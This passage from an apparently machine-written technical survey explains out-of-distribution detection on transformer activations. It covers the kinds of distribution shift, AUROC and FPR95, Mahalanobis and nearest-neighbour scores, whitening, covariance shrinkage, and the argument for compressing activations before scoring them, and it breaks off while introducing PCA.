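# Learned low-dimensional compression of transformer activations for out-of-distribution detection

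## Out-of-distribution inputs and the activations used to detect them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind or origin from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, the developers of a banking assistant might collect customers' requests, sort them into a fixed set of intents (check a balance, transfer money, report a lost card) and train a classifier to assign each new request to one of them. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so if a customer asks how their sports teams are doing, it still picks one of the banking intents, and the customer may get an answer about an account balance.

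Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how often intent classifiers recognise out-of-scope requests. They collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and 1,200 that fit none of them. BERT, fine-tuned on the intents, classified about 96% of the in-scope requests correctly. It recognised only 40% of the out-of-scope requests when they added a 151st class with 100 out-of-scope training examples, and 52% when they instead rejected requests for which its highest class probability was low.

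The usual baseline for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is the classifier's highest class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs. It is misleading as a direct measure of confidence, however, since the paper's handwritten digit classifier gave its top class an average probability of 91% on random noise. Another family of detectors ignores the output and uses the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes before the output.

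### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the data that developers used to fit the model or the detector, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. Almost any two datasets differ in some way, so this definition is of little use until a study specifies which difference makes an input OOD.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, from non-semantic shift, in which the class is familiar but its form is new, as when a network trained on photographs receives a sketch of a dog. Non-semantic shift is also called covariate shift or background shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time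 (a new class) or operates at night (familiar classes, different light). For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) contrasts a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers with a film-review classifier that receives book reviews, where the subject changes but the words of praise stay much the same.

Whether a detector should flag non-semantic shift depends on its purpose. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, point out that an input of a known class from a new domain is ID if the detector is meant to find unknown classes, but OOD if it is meant to find unknown sources. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, count only semantic shift as OOD, reasoning that a classifier can still handle a familiar class from a different corpus. *COOkeD*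 (2025), a study of image detectors, also counts only semantic shift.

The choice of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, a score that rises as a language model assigns lower probability to a text. It measured how often each detector scored a random OOD text as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution (ID) text, so 50% is chance. On news topics absent from training, confidence reached 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. With film reviews as ID and business reviews as OOD, confidence fell to 57.5% and perplexity rose to 98.7%. The sentiment classifier was about as accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) as on the film reviews (93.8%), so its confidence had little reason to drop. A developer who cares only about wrong answers would not want the business reviews flagged,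 as perplexity does.

A second distinction is between near-OOD inputs, which resemble the ID data, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image detectors, the near-OOD sets contain new classes in a similar style, and the far-OOD sets change the style as well. If the ID data are small photographs of objects, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and images of textures or house numbers are far-OOD. For text, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) builds near-OOD tests by withholding some of a dataset's intents from training, and far-OOD tests by bringing in another dataset.

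The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is not firm. Larson and colleagues describe their out-of-scope requests as similar in style, and often in topic, to the in-scope ones, which suggests near-OOD. Cho and colleagues class the same requests as far-OOD, citing a manual check by other researchers, and their error rates support that choice. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID requests, a plain BERT classifier accepted 12% of the out-of-scope requests but 39% of those with withheld intents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the classifier had learned only half as many intents in the second test. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts image datasets into near, mid and far by their measured distance from the ID set in the vector space of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.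 The ordering changes with the choice of ID set. Some OOD inputs are closer to the ID data than those in the usual near-OOD benchmarks. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses the term adjacent OOD for such cases, for example the same face with an expression missing from the training data.

### Activations in a transformer

BERT and most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of other tokens. As a result, "card" ends up with a different vector in "I lost my card" than in "a birthday card for my mother". Image transformers do the same with small patches of a picture. The vector that a layer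 computes for a token, or for the input as a whole, is called an activation.

BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 12 layers and computes 768 numbers per token in each layer. A request of 20 tokens therefore produces 12 × 20 × 768 = 184,320 numbers. Larger language models have more layers and compute thousands of numbers per token in each.

Requests vary in length, but a detector that measures distances needs vectors of one fixed size. Pooling turns the activations of a request's tokens into one such vector. Cho and colleagues average over all tokens. Zhou and colleagues use the activation of the marker token that BERT places before the text, which gathers information from the other tokens. Averaging dilutes unusual activations. If one token in fifty has an unusual activation and the others stay as they were, the average moves by only a fiftieth of the difference.

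A detector's designer must also choose which layer's activations to use. For classifiers, the common choice is the penultimate layer, which feeds the final step that computes class probabilities. By that layer, the network has organized its activations to separate the known classes and may have discarded information that would identify an input as OOD. Cho and colleagues found that using the last layer's activations did not always give the best detection of OOD requests.

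### From activation to alarm

Cho and colleagues describe the prevailing design as extract and score. Detectors with a learned compression add a step between extraction and scoring. The full procedure for the question about sports teams is as follows.

1. The network processes the request, and the detector reads the activations and pools them into a vector *h*.
2. A compression map, which may be a single matrix or a small neural network, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*. The map of Cho and colleagues reduces the 768 numbers from each BERT layer to 64.
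3. A scoring function turns *z* into one number, the OOD score. It may measure the distance from *z* to the centre of the nearest known class, scaled by the spread of the ID data (the Mahalanobis score), or the distance to stored ID vectors (the nearest-neighbour score). A higher score means that the request is more likely OOD.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold. Above it, the assistant gives a fallback reply or hands the request to a person.

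The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs. Larson and colleagues regard a miss as the worse error in a dialogue system, because the customer then gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only prompts the customer to try again. A service that pays staff to review each alarm might weigh the errors differently.

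The network may have learned from large general collections, and developers may train it further on labelled ID examples. In principle, the compression map and the scoring function learn only from ID data, with or without class labels. Contrastive training, which pulls vectors of the same class together, is one way to use the labels. The threshold also comes from ID scores, preferably those of inputs not used in the earlier steps. Because the map has adapted to its training inputs, they tend to score lower than new requests from the same source, and a threshold based on them would reject more than the intended share of customers. Cai and colleagues describe a graph detector with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The guarantee requires a separate ID calibration set whose inputs are statistically interchangeable with the test inputs, and this condition fails once customers change how they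 write.

OOD examples should be used only for the final evaluation. However, Hsu and colleagues note that two influential detectors, ODIN (a refinement of the confidence baseline) and the original Mahalanobis detector, were tuned separately for each OOD dataset on which they were tested. One of ODIN's settings was chosen from 21 candidates using an equal mixture of ID and OOD data. Choosing the layer or the length of *z* based on OOD results would be the same mistake.

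A classifier trained on labelled examples of both ID and OOD inputs works very well when those examples match what will arrive. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* trained a simple word-count classifier on 80% of the test data, including OOD texts, and it scored 99.8% on the measure above at separating film reviews from business reviews. On unseen news topics, a mixture of 36 categories, the same method reached only 72.0%, less than plain confidence. Larson and colleagues found a similar limit when 150 further out-of-scope examples raised BERT's detection rate from 40% to only 59%. Zhou and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will come, so any training sample of them may be the wrong one. A detector fitted to ID data doesn't need such a sample, but it then has no example of how unfamiliar inputs will differ, so whoever designs the compression must assume that the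 directions it keeps are the ones that matter.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results. The yardstick in the text comparison above is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. If *A* is the score of a random OOD input and *B* that of a random ID input, the area equals

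AUROC = P(*A* > *B*) + ½ P(*A* = *B*).

AUROC measures how well the scores rank OOD inputs above ID inputs, and it needs no threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of ID inputs score at or below it. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also score at or below that threshold and so pass as ID. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

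A detector can have a good AUROC but a mediocre FPR95. On a collection of banking requests with half the intents withheld, the method of Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 92.9% and an FPR95 of 35.7%, which means it ranked most pairs correctly but still accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar requests. Cai and colleagues report a graph detector that did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 61.1% and 91.6% of OOD inputs accepted. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward, describes a timing problem in which a detector may separate normal from abnormal scores well but be slow to cross the threshold fixed for deployment.

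Papers define FPR95 differently, so their values may not be comparable. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and Cho and colleagues use the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. The two values come from different points on the same curve, and one can't be calculated from the other.

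### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose the banking assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 35%, close to the result on banking requests above. The detector catches 650 of the 1,000 OOD requests and flags 5% of the 99,000 ID requests, or 4,950. Only 650 of the 5,600 alarms, about 12%, are correct. With equal numbers of ID and OOD requests, 93% of the alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

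Catching more OOD inputs would not fix this by itself. A detector that caught all 1,000 would still raise 4,950 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The banking assistant would need a higher threshold, perhaps one that accepts 99.9% of ID requests and so flags 99 of them. The detector's AUROC and FPR95 do not show how many OOD requests it would catch at that threshold.

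Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is poorly suited to cases where the numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs are very unequal, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of inputs flagged as OOD that are OOD. The area under this curve changes with the proportion of OOD inputs, so it is hard to interpret unless the paper states that proportion.

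Measurements on a related task show the same gap. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One detector had an AUROC of 87.9%. With attacks making up 2% of cases, and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were correct also depended on the harmless cases. It was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A bank whose customers phrase familiar requests in unusual ways should expect a smaller share of its alarms to be correct than the 12% in the example.

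## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

The two most common distance scores are the Mahalanobis score, which summarises the ID data with one mean per class and a matrix describing the spread around it, and the nearest-neighbour score, which keeps the ID vectors themselves. Both work on any vector *z*, compressed or not, and most of the experiments below apply them directly to the activations of the penultimate layer.

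### The Mahalanobis score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the version of the Mahalanobis score that most later detectors build on. The method assumes that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the classes have different means but the same covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

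The mean μ_c of class c is the average of its ID vectors. The shared covariance matrix S pools the deviations of all N vectors from their own class means:

The pooled within-class covariance is S = (1/N) Σᵢ (z_i − m_i)(z_i − m_i)ᵀ, where m_i is the mean of z_i's class.

Subtracting each class's mean first keeps the distance between classes from counting as spread within classes. Pooling the data across classes is necessary in practice because the covariance matrix of a 768-number vector has 295,296 distinct entries, and a single class may have only 100 examples.

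Under this model, the log density of a vector z of length d in class c is

log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det S − (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every class and every input, because the classes share S. Ranking inputs by their highest density in any class is therefore the same as ranking them by

M(z) = the minimum over c of D_c(z), with D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

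M(z) is the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues print it with a minus sign, as a confidence score.

The paper's argument for the Gaussian assumption starts from the classifier's final step. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance S, the term zᵀS⁻¹z cancels when one compares two classes, and the class probabilities have the same form as those of an ordinary neural classifier. The converse does not follow, since a network can have output of this form without Gaussian activations. The paper claims only that the activations "might" be Gaussian.

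In their test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) received photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. The plain score had an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 68% for the highest class probability. Adjusting each input slightly and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers reduced the 45% to 3.6%. These additions have settings that need tuning, which Hsu and colleagues criticised in the original detector, so the 45% figure is the better guide to a detector fitted only to ID data.

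### Whitening

The Mahalanobis score is an ordinary squared distance in a rescaled space. Let W be the inverse square root of S, so that S⁻¹ = WᵀW. Then

D_c(z) = ‖Wz − Wμ_c‖².

Multiplying by W is called whitening. It rotates and stretches the space until the ID vectors vary equally around their class means in every direction, with no correlation between directions. Written out along the principal directions of S,

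D_c(z) = the sum over j of a_j² / λ_j,

where a_j is the deviation from the class mean along direction j and λ_j is the variance of the ID data in that direction. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score where the variance is 0.01, but only 0.0001 where it is 10,000. The score is thus most sensitive in the directions with the least variance, where a small error in the estimated variance also matters most.

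### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

S has no inverse if there is a direction in which the ID vectors do not vary around their class means. This always happens when examples are scarce, because N vectors in C classes can vary around those means in at most N − C directions. For example, five intents with 100 examples each would have variance in at most 495 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

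S_γ = (1 − γ) S + γ v I.

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and γ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. At γ = 1 the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

Another remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the positive variances and gives directions with zero variance a weight of zero. Zhou and colleagues use it and estimate the means and covariance from ID validation data rather than the training set.

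The choice between the pseudo-inverse and shrinkage matters for inputs that deviate in directions where the ID data had no variance. Suppose the variances are 4 and 0, and a test vector deviates from the mean by 2 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. The pseudo-inverse gives 4/4 = 1, an unremarkable score. Shrinkage with γ = 0.1 changes the variances to 3.8 and 0.2 and gives 4/3.8 + 1/0.2, or about 6.1. The pseudo-inverse discards useful evidence if familiar inputs really never vary in the second direction. But if the variance is zero only because the developers had few examples, new ID requests will deviate there too, and with too little shrinkage many of them will trigger false alarms.

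### The nearest-neighbour score

The nearest-neighbour (kNN) score assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every vector by its length, store the ID vectors, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

r_k(z) = ‖z/‖z‖ − u_(k)‖, where u_(k) is the k-th closest stored vector.

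The distance to the kth nearest stored vector also gives an estimate of density. If k of n stored vectors lie within a distance r of a point, the density there is roughly k/(nV), where V is the volume of a ball of radius r. With k and n fixed, a larger r means a lower density. Sun and colleagues had reason to avoid the Gaussian model, because a statistical test rejected it for the vectors of each class in their network.

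Dividing each vector by its length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ID vectors tended to be longer than the OOD ones, so two ID vectors could be far apart merely because both were long.

Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A detector doesn't have to store every vector. With a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and k reduced to 10, FPR95 was 39.2%, compared with 38.5% for the full set.

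One of the scores that Zhou and colleagues test is cosine similarity to the closest stored example. For vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so this score ranks inputs exactly as the normalised kNN score does with k = 1. Because it relies on one stored vector, a single stray example among the stored requests can make an OOD request look familiar. With a larger k, several stored examples would have to be close to the request.

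On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier, the kNN score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9% versus 28%), but it accepted 84% of the images in a set of places as in-distribution, while kNN accepted 48%.

### Two cases in which the scores disagree

Small examples make it easier to see why neither score wins everywhere. Both use raw vectors without length normalisation, and k = 5.

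In the first example, the ID data form two classes of 50 points, centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The test point is the origin, far from every ID point. A detector without class labels might fit one Gaussian to all 100 points. Its mean is the origin, so the test point scores 0, the lowest possible score. The class-wise Mahalanobis score is 50² = 2,500, because the test point is 5 units, or 50 standard deviations, from either class mean.

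In the second, 100 ID points form a single class with standard deviations of 100 and 0.1. The test point lies 1 unit from the centre in the narrow direction. This is 10 standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis distance is 10 and the score, its square, is 100. The ID points are spread so thinly along the wide direction that the fifth-closest to the centre is about 6.3 units away. Moving from the centre to the test point increases that distance by little more than 1%.

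| Score | Two clusters: average ID point | Two clusters: test point | Narrow strip: ID reference | Narrow strip: test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian | 2 | 0 | 2 (average) | 100 |
| Mahalanobis, class-wise | 2 | 2,500 | 2 (average) | 100 |
| Euclidean kNN, k = 5 | under 0.1 | about 4.8 | about 6.3 (centre) | about 6.3 |

The second failure comes from the units of measurement, and whitening corrects it. In the whitened strip, the test point is about 8 units from its fifth-nearest neighbour, while an ID point near the centre is about 0.3 units from its own.

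The two clusters also show that k can be too large. If k exceeds 50, the k-th neighbour of an ID point is in the other cluster, 10 units away, while that of the origin is only 5 units away, so the score ranks the origin as more in-distribution than the ID points. Sun and colleagues kept k below the number of training images per class, using k = 50 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 per class, and k = 200 on CIFAR-100, which has 500.

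Length normalisation also has drawbacks here. It is undefined at the origin, where the length is zero. A test point at (1, 0) is 4 units from the right-hand cluster, but after normalisation it coincides with the cluster's centre.

### Relative Mahalanobis

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why Mahalanobis scores often fail on near-OOD inputs. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and split the score into contributions from each principal direction. OOD inputs deviated more than ID inputs in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their combined contribution to the score obscured the difference in the first 120.

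Their repair subtracts a second distance:

R(z) = the minimum over c of [D_c(z) − D_0(z)],

where D_0 is the Mahalanobis distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all ID vectors without labels. Up to constants, this compares how likely z is under its best class with how likely it is under the ID data in general. Where the classes all have the same mean, the class-wise and overall variances agree and the two contributions cancel.

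Ren and colleagues tested the relative score on near-OOD pairs of image sets, on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, and on the banking-style requests of Larson and colleagues. For networks trained from scratch, it raised AUROC over plain Mahalanobis from 74.9% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and from 53.1% to 69.0% on the DNA sequences. For BERT without fine-tuning, it raised AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0% on the requests. After fine-tuning, it gave no improvement, reaching 97.6% against 97.9% for plain Mahalanobis. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on labels had removed most of the irrelevant variation.

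The relative score was also more stable during training. On the DNA task, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between an early and a late stage, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy would therefore have given a poor detector.

However, the subtraction cancels real evidence along with the noise when an OOD input is unusual only in a direction that all classes share. The narrow strip is the extreme case because it has only one class, so D_c and D_0 are identical and the relative score is 0 for every input.

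*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and keeps the same distance formula. On four near-OOD tests with a small image network, the adjustment raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8%. It also improved the relative score, which suggests that subtracting D_0 doesn't correct every error in the covariance.

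### Vectors of unequal length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some image networks and badly on others. The transformer SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of images from other classes. A less accurate transformer (84.5%) had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the lengths of the vectors. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, its vectors should all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and a single covariance matrix fitted the classes poorly. Longer vectors received higher scores, whether the input was ID or OOD. This explains why the Mahalanobis score fails on some plain black or single-colour images, which produce small activations and therefore short vectors.

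The fix is to divide every vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and at test time. Müller and Hein evaluated this on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. Average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, while the kNN score, which also uses normalised vectors, averaged 48.9%. The average fall was larger, at 10.9 points, on NINCO, whose creators had removed stray ID images. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images, counting a test as failed when the detector accepted more than 10% of the images as ID. SwinV2-B failed ten of these tests before normalisation and none after.

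The results complicate the earlier comparison by Sun and colleagues, which used normalised vectors for kNN but not for the ordinary classifier's Mahalanobis score. On a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, normalisation cut Mahalanobis's FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly below kNN's 47.0%. Even without normalisation, Mahalanobis outperformed kNN on average over the 44 networks.

Relative Mahalanobis gained little on the same networks, averaging 41.8%, and on one ResNet-50 it was 13 points worse than the plain score. These OOD sets are not all near-OOD, so the results do not contradict those of Ren and colleagues. But the relative score is a poor default when the type of OOD input is not known in advance.

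Normalisation made three of the 44 networks slightly worse. Two of these were transformers whose vector lengths already behaved as the Gaussian model predicts, so they had no fault to correct. Since normalisation discards length, a developer can check the lengths of the ID vectors before applying it.

### Distances to all the classes

The scores so far use only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information from the others. They observed that an ID vector is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from the rest, while the distances of an OOD vector are more even. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for ID inputs. With its sign reversed, their score is

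V(z) = the minimum over c of D_c(z) − α × the variance over c of D_c(z),

computed on normalised vectors. The weight α sets the influence of the variance. In the two-cluster example, an ID point has squared distances of about 0 and 10,000 and thus a very large variance, while the origin has 2,500 twice and a variance of 0.

Their theoretical argument relies on neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class gather around their mean late in training and the class means become equally distant from one another. C class means can be equally distant only if there are at least C − 1 dimensions. One of their ImageNet networks has 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes, fewer than the 999 required. The variance term raised its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two.

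Kim and Yoon followed an updated version of the OpenOOD benchmark, with near-OOD and far-OOD sets for each of three ID datasets. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks.

| Score (AUROC / FPR95, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| kNN | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 | 83.4 / 63.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.8 / 47.4 |
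| MahaVar | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

Most of the improvement over plain Mahalanobis comes from normalisation. Adding the variance raises AUROC by about one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and kNN still has the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10. Variance alone is a weak score, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet.

The weight α is a further reason for caution, because Kim and Yoon tuned it for each ImageNet network on validation images from OpenImage-O, also the source of one of their OOD test sets. A developer who has only ID data could not do this. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio of the two terms, which needs no α. On the one network for which they report it, the ratio had an AUROC of 88.4%, against 88.2% for the tuned version.

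### Fine-tuned text transformers

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) reported the early result for text in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned several transformers to classify intents and compared class-wise Mahalanobis distance with the highest class probability on three collections of requests, averaging ten runs. The best model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more varied text. On Larson and colleagues' requests, using Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC from 97.1% to 98.4% and lowered its FPR95 from 12.5% to 7.3%. On SNIPS, a set of seven intents from which they withheld some, FPR95 fell from 18.2% to 11.2%, though the results varied greatly depending on which intents they withheld.

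The advantage of the Mahalanobis score depended on the network. With an older convolutional model on SNIPS, its AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for the class probability. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's success to the arrangement of its vectors. After fine-tuning, the vectors for each intent formed a tight cluster, and the cluster means had almost equal lengths and were nearly orthogonal.

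They also found little difference between class-wise Mahalanobis and a single Gaussian fitted to all intents, which seems at odds with the two-cluster example. In that example, the test point lies on the line through the two class means. The OOD requests instead differed from the ID data mainly outside the 150 or so directions that the 150 intents occupied, where a single Gaussian has very little variance. Ren and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-100, where the directions of largest variance separated ID from OOD inputs and the rest added noise. A rule for choosing which directions to keep could therefore work for one of these networks and fail on the other.

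Later work on text still finds an advantage for Mahalanobis, but a smaller one. When Ren and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT, plain Mahalanobis beat the class probability by less than one point of AUROC. Zhou and colleagues added a contrastive loss to fine-tuning and found that Mahalanobis was generally the best detector of the four scores they tried. A 2024 review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model*, concludes that Mahalanobis retains some advantage on transformers but no absolute lead, and cites one study in which it barely beat cosine distance. Such a small gap would be unsurprising where fine-tuning has already made the clusters tight and their means equal in length, since direction then carries most of the information.

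Most of the remaining errors are on near-OOD requests. For example, Larson and colleagues' dataset has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and Podolskiy and colleagues' detector classified "read my friend's text message" as in-distribution.

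## Why fewer dimensions can help, and when they hide the anomaly

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both work on raw activations, so a developer needs a reason to reduce their dimension first. The usual argument for doing so has four premises.

1. Many dimensions are irrelevant to the difference between ID and OOD inputs, and they add noise to every distance.
2. Developers rarely have enough ID examples to estimate the covariance matrix of a long vector well.
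3. ID activations lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions, so a compression map loses little about them.
4. OOD inputs differ from ID inputs within the dimensions that the map keeps.

The last premise is the weak one because ID data can't show where unfamiliar inputs will differ, though they can show whether the covariance estimate is poor or the activations occupy few dimensions.

### Noise from irrelevant dimensions

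Suppose whitening gives Gaussian ID vectors mean 0 and variance 1 in each of d independent directions. A vector's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of d squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) uses this distribution to set a threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

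If OOD inputs have the same spread as ID inputs but their mean is a distance of 6 away, their expected squared distance is d + 36. How well a detector can use the extra 36 to separate the two groups depends on how much the distances of ID inputs vary. The AUROC values below are computed as if both sets of scores were normally distributed.

| | All 4,096 dimensions | 64 dimensions, shift kept | 64 random dimensions | 64 dimensions, shift discarded |
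|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected increase | 36 | 36 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of ID scores | 90.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Increase in standard deviations | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Approximate AUROC | 61% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Reducing the number of dimensions does not improve detection by itself. A random choice of 64 directions keeps on average only 1/64 of the squared shift, which makes the detector worse than one that uses the full vector. To match the full vector, a map from d dimensions to q must keep at least a fraction √(q/d) of the squared shift. In this example, that fraction is one eighth, or 4.5 of the 36.

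Nearest-neighbour distances suffer from a related problem, one aspect of the curse of dimensionality. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) cites a 1999 result by Beyer and colleagues that, as dimensions increase, the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest of a set of random points shrinks towards zero relative to the nearest distance. The paper gives the example of 50,000 points spread randomly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of 0.9958 to hold ten of the points, because 0.9958²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 10/50,000, so the "neighbourhood" of a test point spans nearly the full width of the space in every dimension.

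By the same formula, the smaller cube would still need sides of 0.88 in 64 dimensions, so compression would help little if activations filled their space evenly. The third premise says that they don't, and to that extent it weakens the first. For Gaussian ID data with variance λ_j in direction j, the squared Euclidean distance from the mean has a standard deviation of √(2 Σ λ_j²), so directions in which the ID data barely vary add almost no noise. The Mahalanobis score whitens the data, which gives those directions the same weight as the rest, so the noise argument applies more strongly to it than to Euclidean kNN. Euclidean kNN has less noisy distances but misses small deviations in narrow directions, as in the strip example above.

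Shorter vectors also save storage. One million vectors of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, take up 3.07 GB, compared with 0.26 GB for vectors of 64 numbers. The saving matters mostly for kNN, and it is a modest reason to compress, given that Sun and colleagues could discard 99% of their stored vectors with little loss in performance.

### Covariance from too few examples

An estimate of the covariance matrix can be poor even when there are enough examples for the matrix to have an inverse. Rippel and colleagues note that the estimate is well-conditioned only when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions.

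Suppose we estimate variances from 1,000 requests, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and the true variance is 1 in every direction. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimates will range from about 0.015 to 3.5. Since the Mahalanobis score divides by these estimates, it gives some directions about 230 times the weight of others, though all are equally informative. The requests used for the estimate have an average score of 768, but new requests from the same customers average about 3,300. With vectors of 64 numbers, the estimated variances range from 0.56 to 1.6, and new requests average 68.

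Compression reduces the effect of error in the covariance estimate, but more data and shrinkage can do so without discarding any dimensions. Fitting on 20,000 requests lowers the average score of new requests in 768 dimensions to about 800. For shrinkage, Rippel and colleagues set the strength with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that needs only the ID data. The covariance argument for compression is therefore strong for a new product with a few hundred labelled requests and weak for ImageNet, which has more than a million images.

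### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to learn a compression map. It needs neither class labels nor further training of the network.

1. Compute the mean μ of the ID activations and subtract it from each activation h.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred activations.
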